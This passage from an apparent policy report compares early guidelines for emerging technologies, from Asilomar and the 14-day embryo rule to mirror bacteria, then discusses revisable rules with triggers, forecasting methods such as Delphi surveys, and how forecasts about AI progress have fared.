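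On the third day of the conference, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, whose signatories included molecular biologists. The letter objected to scientists making such decisions without the public, and the conference never formally discussed it. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that quotes him, argues that the organisers narrowed the question to the risk they understood best, an accidental escape from a laboratory. They excluded ethics and biological weapons from the agenda and gave little thought to farming, patents or food. Those subjects caused some of the most bitter disputes when companies began to sell genetically modified crops, with boycotts, import restrictions and a case at the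 World Trade Organization.

Berg and Singer reply that they left these subjects out deliberately, partly because they lacked time and partly because the applications were speculative and far off. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the few non-scientists at the meeting recalls that participants at a reunion 25 years later agreed Asilomar had succeeded only because the organisers narrowed the questions.

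Both sides are partly right. The conference's statement mentioned that serious problems might arise in industry, medicine and agriculture, and the 1976 guidelines prohibited releasing modified organisms into the environment for the time being. So the scientists had recognized that people might release the organisms deliberately. They did not foresee that people would object to modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as who would own the seeds. A few farmers at the meeting might have raised these objections, which more time spent on virology would not have revealed.

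Cambridge, Massachusetts, provides some evidence that including the public would not necessarily have wrecked the agreement. In 1976 the city council temporarily banned some of the research and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that the lasting effect was to make the hazards a question of urban public health. The area later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

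Asilomar tests a fairly modest version of the case for early guidelines, because the participants were writing rules for experiments they wanted to do that year. Grace found little evidence that they prepared for any risk more than fifteen years away.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's rule on human embryos came much further ahead of the technology it limited. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock how to regulate the new field. In 1984 the committee proposed that researchers should keep no human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made the limit law in 1990. Bristows' *Human embryo research* notes that keeping an embryo alive for longer was purely hypothetical at the time.

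*The 14-day rule for embryo research* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) gives the exact limit as 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The streak is a faint line that shows where the body's axis will form. After about this stage an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people regard this stage as the start of an individual.

The committee needed hardly any foresight to write this rule. It had to suppose that somebody might one day be able and willing to grow embryos for longer, but did not have to predict how or when. Warnock also wanted a limit that inspectors could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14".

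*Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (Devaney, 2025) praises the rule for standing the test of time for well over three decades while allowing valuable research. However, nobody could have broken the rule until around 2016, when better techniques brought the limit within reach. Researchers have obeyed it since then, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that they now destroy embryos on day 14 that they could have kept alive, because the law requires it. The rule therefore changes what researchers do, an effect that nobody can show for many other guidelines.

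Pressure to change the 14-day rule grew as soon as it began to limit embryo research. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its fixed 14-day limit in May 2021 (Genetic Literacy Project, *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed*, 2021). In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days, partly to improve understanding of miscarriage and genetic conditions (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). More than 100 members of the public were due to discuss the options at the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026).

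The committee's limit was a moral compromise that never depended on what laboratories could do, so a new technique does not by itself make it wrong. Some people see the technique as proof that the limit lasted only because it did not hold back research, and they are partly right. Researchers can now describe the benefits of going past the limit, which were once a guess and were missing from the discussion in 1984. The committee also did not foresee that there might be a way around the limit. In 2023 researchers used stem cells to grow structures that resemble a two-week-old embryo, without an egg or sperm, and the 1990 act does not clearly cover them.

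### Blinding laser weapons

Governments banned blinding lasers when the weapons were nearly ready, so it was not hard to forecast that they would soon spread. Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and aim guns. According to a Red Cross statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the new weapons could be as small as a rifle and could permanently blind a person from up to several kilometres away. They were on the verge of large-scale production. Inter Press Service mentioned unconfirmed reports that soldiers had already used lasers as weapons in the Iran–Iraq war and the former Yugoslavia.

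Sweden had first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, and tried again without success in 1988. A US legal memorandum reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cited this history as a sign that a ban had no international support. Governments meeting in Vienna agreed to one in 1995, 22 years after Sweden's first proposal and only when they could see the weapon coming.

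The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995)* bans states from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, whether blinding is the laser's only combat function or one of several. States must also take feasible precautions when they use other lasers. The protocol does not cover blinding as a side effect of a legitimate use, such as measuring the range to a tank. *New Limits on Warfare Technology (1996)* calls it the first ban in more than a century on a specific weapon before it was widely deployed.

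The protocol on blinding laser weapons came into force in 1998, and 109 states have joined. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it provides for no inspections or sanctions and allows states to develop and stockpile the weapons. Without inspections, outsiders can't tell how many exist. Nobody has documented wide use of the weapons since the protocol came into force. The ban may be the reason, but blinding lasers may also have been less useful than generals expected, since a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot that person instead.

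The same conference's two main tasks, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, were to strengthen the rules on landmines and to consider a ban on certain lasers. Governments agreed only on the laser ban. Hardly anyone had fielded those lasers, while many armies relied on mines, so this is the result the Collingridge dilemma would predict. The comparison is imperfect, because mines were probably more useful to armies from the start and would have been hard to ban at any time. It was also not too late to act on mines, since most of the world's governments signed a separate treaty against them in 1997 and the years after, but by then mines had injured a great many civilians.

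### Heritable genome editing

Asilomar became a model for how scientists should deal with a risky new technique. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that its legacy is this approach to self-regulation more than any particular rule. In 2017, AI researchers named a set of principles after it. CRISPR, a method of editing genes that is cheaper and easier to use than earlier ones, was a harder test of the model. If doctors edit an embryo and implant it, the child can pass the changes on to later generations.

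In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Researchers could already edit human embryos in a dish, but nobody had reported a pregnancy from one. *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), which presented the organisers' conclusions, stated that it would be irresponsible to use such editing in patients until the safety questions had been settled and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. It allowed laboratory research to continue, provided that nobody used the edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

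The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* called the summit's conclusion inconclusive. This was a fair criticism of the second condition, because the organisers did not explain whose consensus counted or who would announce that it had been reached. They also had no power to enforce the first condition. Many countries already had laws or regulations against this kind of editing, but the summit could only appeal to scientists' sense of responsibility.

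In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, it emerged that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers criticised the work for its inadequate medical reason, poor study design and secrecy. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

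The specialists' predictions were reasonably good. They had warned that editing could be inaccurate and that someone might go ahead too soon, and both concerns proved justified. Their rule failed because one determined researcher with a clinic and modest funding could ignore it. It may still have restrained other scientists, though nobody knows how many would have tried without it, and it gave everyone a standard by which to condemn He within days.

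The second committee, chaired by Baltimore, also changed the rule. It still called clinical use irresponsible for now, but said it was time to define a "translational pathway" toward trials, a set of standards that researchers would have to meet first. Its new criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and long-term follow-up. It replaced the requirement for broad societal consensus with "attention to societal effects", which is much easier to satisfy. Some people will see this as a sensible revision, and others as scientists weakening a promise they had made to the public.

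### Self-replicating nanomachines

The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit organisation, wrote guidelines for nanotechnology before there was anything to regulate. Its co-founder, the engineer Eric Drexler, had described in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* how molecule-sized machines might one day build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that if such machines escaped and could live on ordinary matter, they might spread faster than people could stop them, a danger that became known as the "grey goo" problem.

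The institute held a workshop in 1999 and published its guidelines the following year. The central rule was that nobody should build a machine that could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers were to make their machines depend on something that does not occur in nature, such as an artificial fuel or instructions broadcast from outside. They were also to prevent the machines from evolving. The drafters cited the recombinant DNA guidelines as a precedent and revised their own several times.

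Nobody has built a free-roaming replicator. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would not need one, because a stationary factory would be simpler and more efficient. If they are right, an accident is less likely, but someone could still build replicators to cause harm.

The guidelines have therefore neither succeeded nor failed. They contain a clear, checkable prohibition, which will give engineers a starting point if the machines ever become possible. But the rule was written before anyone could know which organisations would build the machines, what they would run on or which agency would have authority over them. Writing it took little effort. The larger drawback was probably that the idea of runaway machines drew attention away from duller problems, such as whether inhaled nanoparticles are toxic. Nordmann complained about this sort of neglect.

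### Mirror-image bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the most recent case. Like the nanomachines, they do not exist, but the response to them has been very different. Many molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Some scientists worry that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise it, and that few natural enemies could control it.

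In December 2024, 38 prominent scientists published a warning about mirror life. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that the scientists behind the accompanying technical report called for a moratorium on creating mirror organisms. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree that nobody should make them, including some who had previously been trying to. Their decision to give up their own research goal is stronger evidence that the warning had an effect than signatures from scientists who had no such goal.

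The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported objections to the analysis from Dr Perrin, an immunologist, who thought the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond, what makes a microbe harmful, and the many drugs that might work. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist and one of the report's authors, replied that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed because an accidental release could devastate the world. He explained why the question matters but did not answer the criticism about immunity. In 2025, a German biosafety committee independently examined the analysis, the kind of outside check that Asilomar's panels did not have.

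Institutions have since begun to respond, mostly with statements. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter about biological risks, lists the steps taken by July 2026. The World Health Organization and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published short explanations of the risk and the need for rules. An American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation jointly called for national and international frameworks and repeated that nobody should ever create such organisms. The British government committed to work on identifying and reducing the risk. None of these steps is a binding prohibition, and the moratorium still depends on scientists choosing to comply.

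Carnegie gives a reason to expect better results with mirror bacteria than with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, and some people early on also expected peaceful explosions to be useful for digging. Mirror bacteria, by most accounts, offer no substantial benefit to anyone, so a ban would take little away from the people who have to obey it. The world would also lose fairly little if the scientists are wrong about the danger.

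### Features that may explain the results

| Case | Specific prohibited act | Few actors | Body with power over funding or licences | Procedure for revision | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes, the NIH | Yes, from 1978 | Followed, then relaxed |
| 14-day limit | Yes | Yes, licensed laboratories | Yes, the HFEA | Only through Parliament | Followed, now under pressure |
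| Blinding lasers | Yes, but narrow | Yes, mainly states | No | Review conferences | No documented wide use |
| Heritable editing | Yes, but with vague conditions | No | Not the summit itself | Yes, repeated summits | Broken in 2018 |
| Nanomachines | Yes | None yet | No | Yes, by the drafters | Untested |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Yes, so far | Not for this purpose | Informal | Too early to judge |

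All six groups named an act they wanted to prevent, so naming one does not by itself explain why some rules worked better. The two rules with the clearest record of compliance each had the backing of an institution that could take away a researcher's money or licence. The one rule that somebody openly broke came from a committee without such power, in a field that many laboratories could enter. It had a procedure for revision, but that did not prevent the breach. Revision did help the recombinant DNA guidelines, because scientists had less reason to defy rules they expected to see relaxed. The 14-day limit, however, has become harder to defend, partly because only Parliament can change it.

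The laser protocol does not fit the pattern well, since it has no enforcement body and seems to have held. A better explanation may be that states gave up little, because the weapon was of doubtful value. Embryo researchers likewise spent three decades obeying a limit they could not have reached. He Jiankui, by contrast, expected fame from breaking the guidelines. But biologists after Asilomar accepted real delays and expensive laboratories, so having little to lose cannot be the only reason people follow guidelines.

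Six chosen cases cannot prove a rule. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover only a few. Two of the six have no result yet. People also remember Asilomar because it seemed to work, while guidelines that everybody ignored are harder to find. Anyone who fills in such a table also already knows the results. A fairer test would start with a complete list of early guidelines from some period, have one group score their features and another score the results, and only then compare the two.

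The accuracy of the forecasts does not distinguish the guidelines that succeeded from those that failed, so the table omits it. The scientists at Asilomar worried about hazards that barely existed, but their rule was workable and they could loosen it as they learned more. The organisers of the 2015 summit understood the dangers of editing embryos fairly well, but someone did it anyway within three years.

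## How to write rules that allow for wrong predictions

David Collingridge thought decisions about technology should be easy to revise, as the recombinant DNA guidelines proved to be. He looked for ways to keep late changes easy because he did not expect better forecasting to solve his dilemma.

### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge called a decision corrigible if it is easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply" and the mistake imposes only small costs that they can soon remove (quoted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). He also regarded choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open as equivalent advice.

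Suppose a power company expects demand to grow by 1,000 megawatts over ten years. It can build one large station now or add a 100-megawatt unit every year. If demand stops growing after three years, a company adding small units can stop building, but if it built the large station, it has paid for 700 megawatts that nobody needs. Small units usually cost more per megawatt. If they cost 20 percent more, and growth will either stop after three years or last for all ten, the small units are cheaper on average when the chance of an early stop is above about 24 percent.

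Genus and Stirling describe other parts of Collingridge's remedy. When nobody knew what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less money if they have to abandon them. He wanted people to keep monitoring entrenched technologies, and he wanted experts to disagree in public. He worried that a few experts could dominate a field, as Robert Kehoe did in research on lead in the 1930s. Kehoe's findings determined a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. Collingridge also wanted decisions to proceed in small steps, with each affected group holding a veto.

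Many writers quote the dilemma but leave out this answer. Genus and Stirling found many citations of the dilemma, but little engagement with the rest of his argument, in the literature on responsible innovation, a movement to involve scientists and the public in steering research. These writers mainly use the dilemma to introduce a problem that their own proposals, such as earlier public discussion, are meant to solve, so they don't need the rest of the argument. Governments probably also find his remedy less welcome than public discussion, because it would have them stop subsidising favoured technologies and avoid any project they cannot carry out in small steps. A ministry that has already chosen a large project will find it easier to consult the public about how to build it than to drop it.

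Croy raises a more serious problem. Corrigibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring car exhaust for a form of pollution that scientists had not discovered. If the mistakes turned out to be rare or trivial, the money would be wasted. Croy argues that people who knew nothing about the future would have no reason to prefer the corrigible option and might as well choose at random.

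Croy is right that the remedy depends on some prediction, but it may not need much. The power company only has to judge whether the chance of an early stop is above or below 24 percent, which is easier than forecasting demand for each year. Croy thinks that for most technologies, what people know about the effects falls between complete ignorance and reliable knowledge. People could foresee the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a petrol car in 1908. He recommends that at least some of the options under development be corrigible.

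The remedy works badly when harm is slow to appear. Asbestos workers developed lung cancer about twenty years after they were exposed, so nobody could have discovered that mistake quickly, however easy it was to correct. Small steps may also be too slow in an emergency. Genus and Stirling concede this about climate change, which seems to require large changes soon.

### The parts of a revisable rule

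Collingridge wrote mostly about technologies, but rules can also be cheap or costly to correct. A rule is easier to correct if it has a trigger, a named person who checks the trigger, a prepared response, a review date and an expiry clause. An imaginary technology can show how these fit together. Suppose specialists in 2027 predict that a "sleep cap" will go on sale by 2032 and let adults work safely on four hours' sleep, and that employers will then press their staff to wear one and work longer. A parliament could pass this rule:

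1. This rule takes effect when the yearly labour survey finds that 3 percent of workers use a sleep cap at least once a week.
2. The chief labour inspector checks the figure every March and publishes it.
3. From then on, no employer may require staff to wear a cap or reward them for wearing one.
4. Two years after the rule takes effect, the inspector reports to parliament on working hours, accidents and any harm that nobody expected.
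5. The rule expires at the end of 2040 unless parliament renews it.

If the forecast is right, caps go on sale in 2032 and the inspector finds in March 2034 that 3 percent of workers use them. The ban begins at once because parliament settled its wording seven years earlier. By 2036 the inspector has two years of evidence, and parliament can keep the ban, change it or repeal it.

If caps arrive late, in 2037, the rule requires little more in the meantime than an extra survey question. It takes effect in 2039 but expires in 2040, before the inspector's report is due. The drafters allowed for a wrong date in the trigger but forgot to do so in the expiry clause. They could fix this by starting the expiry period when the rule takes effect and having parliament vote every ten years on whether to keep an unused rule.

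The forecast can also be wrong about the harm. If nobody ever makes a working cap, the rule expires unused. It would be worse if caps became popular with students, who wore them before exams and damaged their memories. The labour survey does not count students, so the rule would never take effect and the inspector would never have to report. A better draft would let a health official call a review at any time. The ban could also do harm, for example if surgeons on night shifts make fewer mistakes with a cap and hospitals cannot require one. The inspector would probably discover this at the two-year review, after some patients had suffered.

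A revisable rule therefore works better when specialists get the date wrong, as they often do, than when they get the harm wrong. The trigger still has to be chosen carefully. At 1 percent of workers, the ban might begin because of a passing fad, while at 20 percent, employers might already have reorganised their shifts around the caps. AI companies have since written triggers based on a model's capabilities into their own safety policies.

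### When an early rule is worth its cost

A simple model can show what an early rule has to achieve. Its figures are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose a technology causes a harm of size H with probability p. An early rule costs c whether or not the harm occurs, and it removes a share s of the harm. The alternative is to wait and respond only if the harm appears, which costs C and removes a share w. The expected costs are

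early: c + p(1 − s)H

late: p[(1 − w)H + C]

and acting early is better when

c < p[(s − w)H + C].

Let p = 0.2, H = 100, w = 0.2 and C = 10. If the early rule removes half of the harm, it is worth up to 0.2 × (30 + 10) = 8. If the drafters have poor foresight and the rule removes only a quarter of the harm, it is worth up to 0.2 × (5 + 10) = 3. The table also shows two other changes.

| Assumption | Most that the early rule is worth |
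|---|---|
| Original figures, with s = 0.5 | 8 |
| The rule is badly aimed, so s = 0.25 | 3 |
| The harm is half as likely, so p = 0.1 | 4 |
| The late response works twice as well, so w = 0.4 | 4 |

In this example, knowing which rule would work matters slightly more than knowing how likely the harm is, though public arguments about a new technology tend to focus on the likelihood.

The model can also show the value of a trigger. Suppose the harm can occur only if a certain capability appears, which has a 25 percent chance, and that the harm then follows 80 percent of the time. The overall probability of harm is still 0.2. A rule that costs 1 to draft and 10 to obey would cost 11 if it started immediately, which is more than the 8 it is worth. If people have to obey it only once the capability appears, the expected cost falls to 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5, so the rule is worth having. But if the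 rule removes only a quarter of the harm, it is worth 3, which is less than its expected cost even with the trigger.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. People who wait may learn how to design a much better response, or that they do not need one. The rule itself can do harm, as the ban on requiring caps did in the hospital, and c would have to include that harm. An early rule can also block a better one, because companies that have spent money on complying may oppose a replacement, and politicians may feel that they have already dealt with the problem. However, the model also leaves out anything more that a government with an early rule might do when the harm appears, and including this would make acting early look better.

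### Institutions for looking ahead

Someone has to make the forecasts behind such rules and notice when those forecasts are wrong. Governments have tried to do this through technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely consequences before people adopt it widely, and environmental impact assessment, which does the same for projects such as dams and roads. The United States Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, and several European parliaments still have similar offices.

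Edward Parson concludes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that both kinds of assessment have rarely guided society's decisions about risks in advance. Assessors moved on to easier questions, or their work largely became procedural. He blames this mainly on how benefits and harms are distributed. An innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and concrete and to go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone. Parson offers his conclusion as a general judgement and does not count assessments. Some may have worked unnoticed by discouraging companies from proposing projects that would have looked bad in a report.

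David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, proposed a more continuous approach called anticipatory governance. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* defines it as a broad capacity across society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston (2010) insists in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* that anticipation differs from prediction. He connects anticipation with "capacity", meaning the ability to prepare for several plausible futures without choosing one as the forecast.

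Guston's approach has three activities. In foresight, researchers write scenarios and ask scientists to remove technical errors. In engagement, members of the public discuss the scenarios with scientists. In integration, social scientists work inside laboratories during the research. He thinks the three must happen together, because the public needs scenarios to discuss and laboratory scientists need to hear what the public values.

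Guston's centre tried all of this on nanotechnology, with $6.2 million from the US National Science Foundation for 2005 to 2010. In 2008 it ran a citizens' forum on human enhancement in six places across the country. It also held a scenario workshop with researchers who were designing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and they changed the focus of their research as a result. The workshop therefore influenced a technology at an early stage, though Guston does not show that it prevented any harm. He admits that the centre only demonstrated its methods, and he asks who would run a citizens' forum to influence policy directly.

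*The Pumpkin or the Tiger?* (Guston, 2012) defends looking ahead without predicting by comparing two chemists. Michael Polanyi wrote in 1962 that during a radio programme in January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity. Polanyi concluded that nobody can steer science. But Frederick Soddy had been writing about atomic energy since 1903, and during the First World War he came to fear its use as a weapon, although he had no idea how anyone would release the energy. Guston compares research to a jigsaw puzzle in which a few orange and black pieces could belong to a pumpkin or a tiger. He thinks people should start asking about the tiger while the picture could still be either.

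The story is good evidence that a specialist can see a danger decades ahead. It is weak evidence that this happens often, because Guston chose a warning that came true, and "grey goo" would have passed the same plausibility test. Soddy also failed to convince the public or most of his colleagues, so his foresight led to no rule.

The OECD's *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance* (2021) uses the term in a way that is easier to put into practice. It means building foresight into all parts of government, for example by setting up special units. Such a unit could check the triggers of revisable rules, but it could also end up like technology assessment, writing reports that nobody has to act on.

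### Asking experts in rounds

Governments and companies often collect forecasts through a Delphi survey, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. For the sleep cap, the organisers might ask twenty experts when 3 percent of workers will use one. If the middle half of the answers lies between 2031 and 2040, the organisers send this range to everyone and ask those outside it to defend or change their answers. An expert who said 2060 might explain that the caps overheat, and the others could then consider this. After the last round, the organisers report a statistic such as the median.

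The experts stay anonymous to one another, which prevents the most talkative or senior person from deciding the result. In a series of experiments with university students, this procedure usually made a group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion usually made them less accurate. But the students were answering almanac-style questions about facts that already existed. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions usually converge strongly from one round to the next. People may converge because they have heard good reasons or because they are tired of defending an unusual answer, so agreement alone is poor evidence that a forecast is right.

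Organisers also take shortcuts. According to *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), they seldom repeat the questionnaire more than once or twice, and they often ask for a single figure without written reasons. If they ask only for a figure, an expert who knows about the overheating has no way to tell the others.

A policy Delphi is instead used to find out where experts disagree about what to do. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran one on European AI governance in 2024, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second, including 12 who had also answered the first. The experts rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, then how important different policies were, and could explain each answer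 in writing.

The respondents wanted things they did not expect to get. For example, 86 percent thought it desirable to have strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28 percent thought it likely. Also, 81 percent thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years.

In the second questionnaire, 18 experts rated factors that would keep the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, useful as the technology changes. They rated each factor from 1 to 5, so the highest possible total for a factor was 90.

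| Factor | Total score |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for the authorities that enforce the law | 80 |
| Updating the law through implementing and delegated acts | 71 |
| A definition of AI that is not tied to one technique | 65 |
| Rules that depend on the level of risk | 65 |
| Technical standards written with industry | 64 |
| Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision | 61 |

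The experts gave their two highest scores to the people who apply a rule and to delegated acts, which let the European Commission change details of a law without passing a new one. They cared less about clever drafting. Ojanen and colleagues cite similar evidence from European telecommunications law, which adapted to new technology for years even as legislators became less committed to applying it flexibly. For the sleep cap, an inspector with enough staff may matter more than a perfectly chosen trigger.

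With so few experts, the small differences between the last four scores mean little. Only two people from industry answered the first questionnaire and one the second, which may explain why 80 percent of the panel opposed relying on self-regulation. The organisers gave the panel only general findings from the first round and let new people join the second. This widened the range of views but made the exercise more like two linked surveys than the RAND procedure. The results are opinions about what will work, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they fit the history of the DNA and embryo rules, where an agency could withhold money or a licence.

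### Precaution or permission by default

Even a well-drafted rule has to specify what people may do before the evidence arrives. Supporters of precaution would restrict a potentially dangerous technology until its developers show it is safe enough, while supporters of permission by default would allow it until somebody shows it does serious harm.

Parson argues for more precaution when the stakes are high and knowledge is poor. His example is gene-editing kits, which sold for about $200 when he wrote. Once thousands of hobbyists have them at home, it is hard to supervise what they make, so a government that wants control has to act earlier, on the research or the sale. Parson accepts that acting early will sometimes mean controlling too much. He therefore wants regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the controls as they learn, and he would give technical agencies more power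 to do so. He admits that this would move authority away from elected bodies and make it harder for companies to challenge decisions.

He also gives a reason to distrust promises to correct mistakes later. Donald Ludwig and his colleagues studied natural resources such as fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much people can safely take. They argued that political pressure leads governments to choose optimistic estimates and allow too much fishing. The same pressure could affect how a rule is revised, because the companies that profit from a technology will attend every review, while the people it may harm in ten years do not yet know they are at risk.

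The opposing case starts from the fact, which Parson accepts, that most innovations do more good than harm. Developers can never prove that a product will cause no harm, so a precautionary rule has to say how much proof is enough, and its supporters often leave this vague. Delay can also harm people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug. Society learns about a technology largely by using it, so if parliament had banned sleep caps in 2027, nobody would have found out whether they help surgeons. People have adapted to many inventions that once alarmed them, and courts can punish fraud and negligence without a special law. Croy adds that when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS treatment, it can be reasonable to accept a less flexible approach to move faster.

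These are good arguments for allowing a technology whose harms appear soon and stop when people stop using it. They are much weaker when the harm spreads by itself or cannot be undone, because permission by default relies on correcting mistakes. The decision model also supports an early rule against a large but unlikely harm. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 100 and its probability is only 0.2 percent, a rule that removes half of it is worth about 6, nearly as much as in the original example. However, nobody can measure such a small probability for a technology that does not exist, and supporters of permission can fairly question whether the rule would remove half of the harm.

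Governments can also choose something between these two positions. Guston lists licences, liability for damage, testing, technical standards and codes of conduct as alternatives to simply going ahead or banning something. A rule with a trigger can combine the two defaults by permitting a technology at first and requiring proof of safety once it reaches a stated capability or number of users. That would be a sensible policy for sleep caps, but for an organism that could copy itself and spread, the trigger would have to come before anyone made one.

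## How forecasts about advanced AI have turned out

A rule that takes effect when a specified event occurs can still work if forecasters get the date wrong, but it is less likely to work if they misjudge the harm. Since 2022, several groups have asked precise questions about AI and recorded the answers, so it is now possible to check which of these mistakes forecasters make. Most forecasters expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did. Predictions about elections and jobs have a more mixed record.

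### Too early for decades, then too late

For much of AI's history, researchers expected too much too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This happened, but it took 39 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that humanlike computers would exist by about 2010. These examples come from the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), which lists forecasts that failed or are still open and leaves out those that came true, so they can't show how often specialists were wrong.

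More recent researchers gave much later dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared three surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do every job.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
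|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

None of these dates has arrived, but the answers already look unreliable. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two columns describe nearly the same event, yet their dates are between 69 and 104 years apart. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. In 2023, people asked for the year with a 50 percent chance put it 17 years away, while people asked for the chance by a given year put it 34 years away. The date in the first column also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT launched. A committee that had based a rule's expiry date on the 2022 answer would have had to rewrite the rule the next year.

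AI could often do individual tasks sooner than forecast. For example, researchers in 2022 thought AI was further from writing simple Python code than it was (80,000 Hours, *Shrinking AGI timelines*). The error was much larger in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow.

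Other specialists came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first paper from an expert panel that began in 2025, reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2040. Todd gave a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advance, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

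The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, held a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, including specialists and superforecasters with excellent records on world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. On four measures of AI progress, the specialists had given what happened an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Specialists had given that a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. The specialists' forecasts were closer, but a committee that relied on either group would not have expected the gold-medal score.

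Todd's review covers roughly the 18 months to October 2026. He ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate because they underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, it would have been fairly accurate to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in that scenario.

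These misses are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated misses would be. Better models raise scores in mathematics, coding and computer use at the same time, and they help companies sell more, so someone who underestimated how fast models would improve would have missed on every question. Eighteen months is also a short period to judge by. A review of the 18 months after Minsky's forecast would have found that he expected too much progress.

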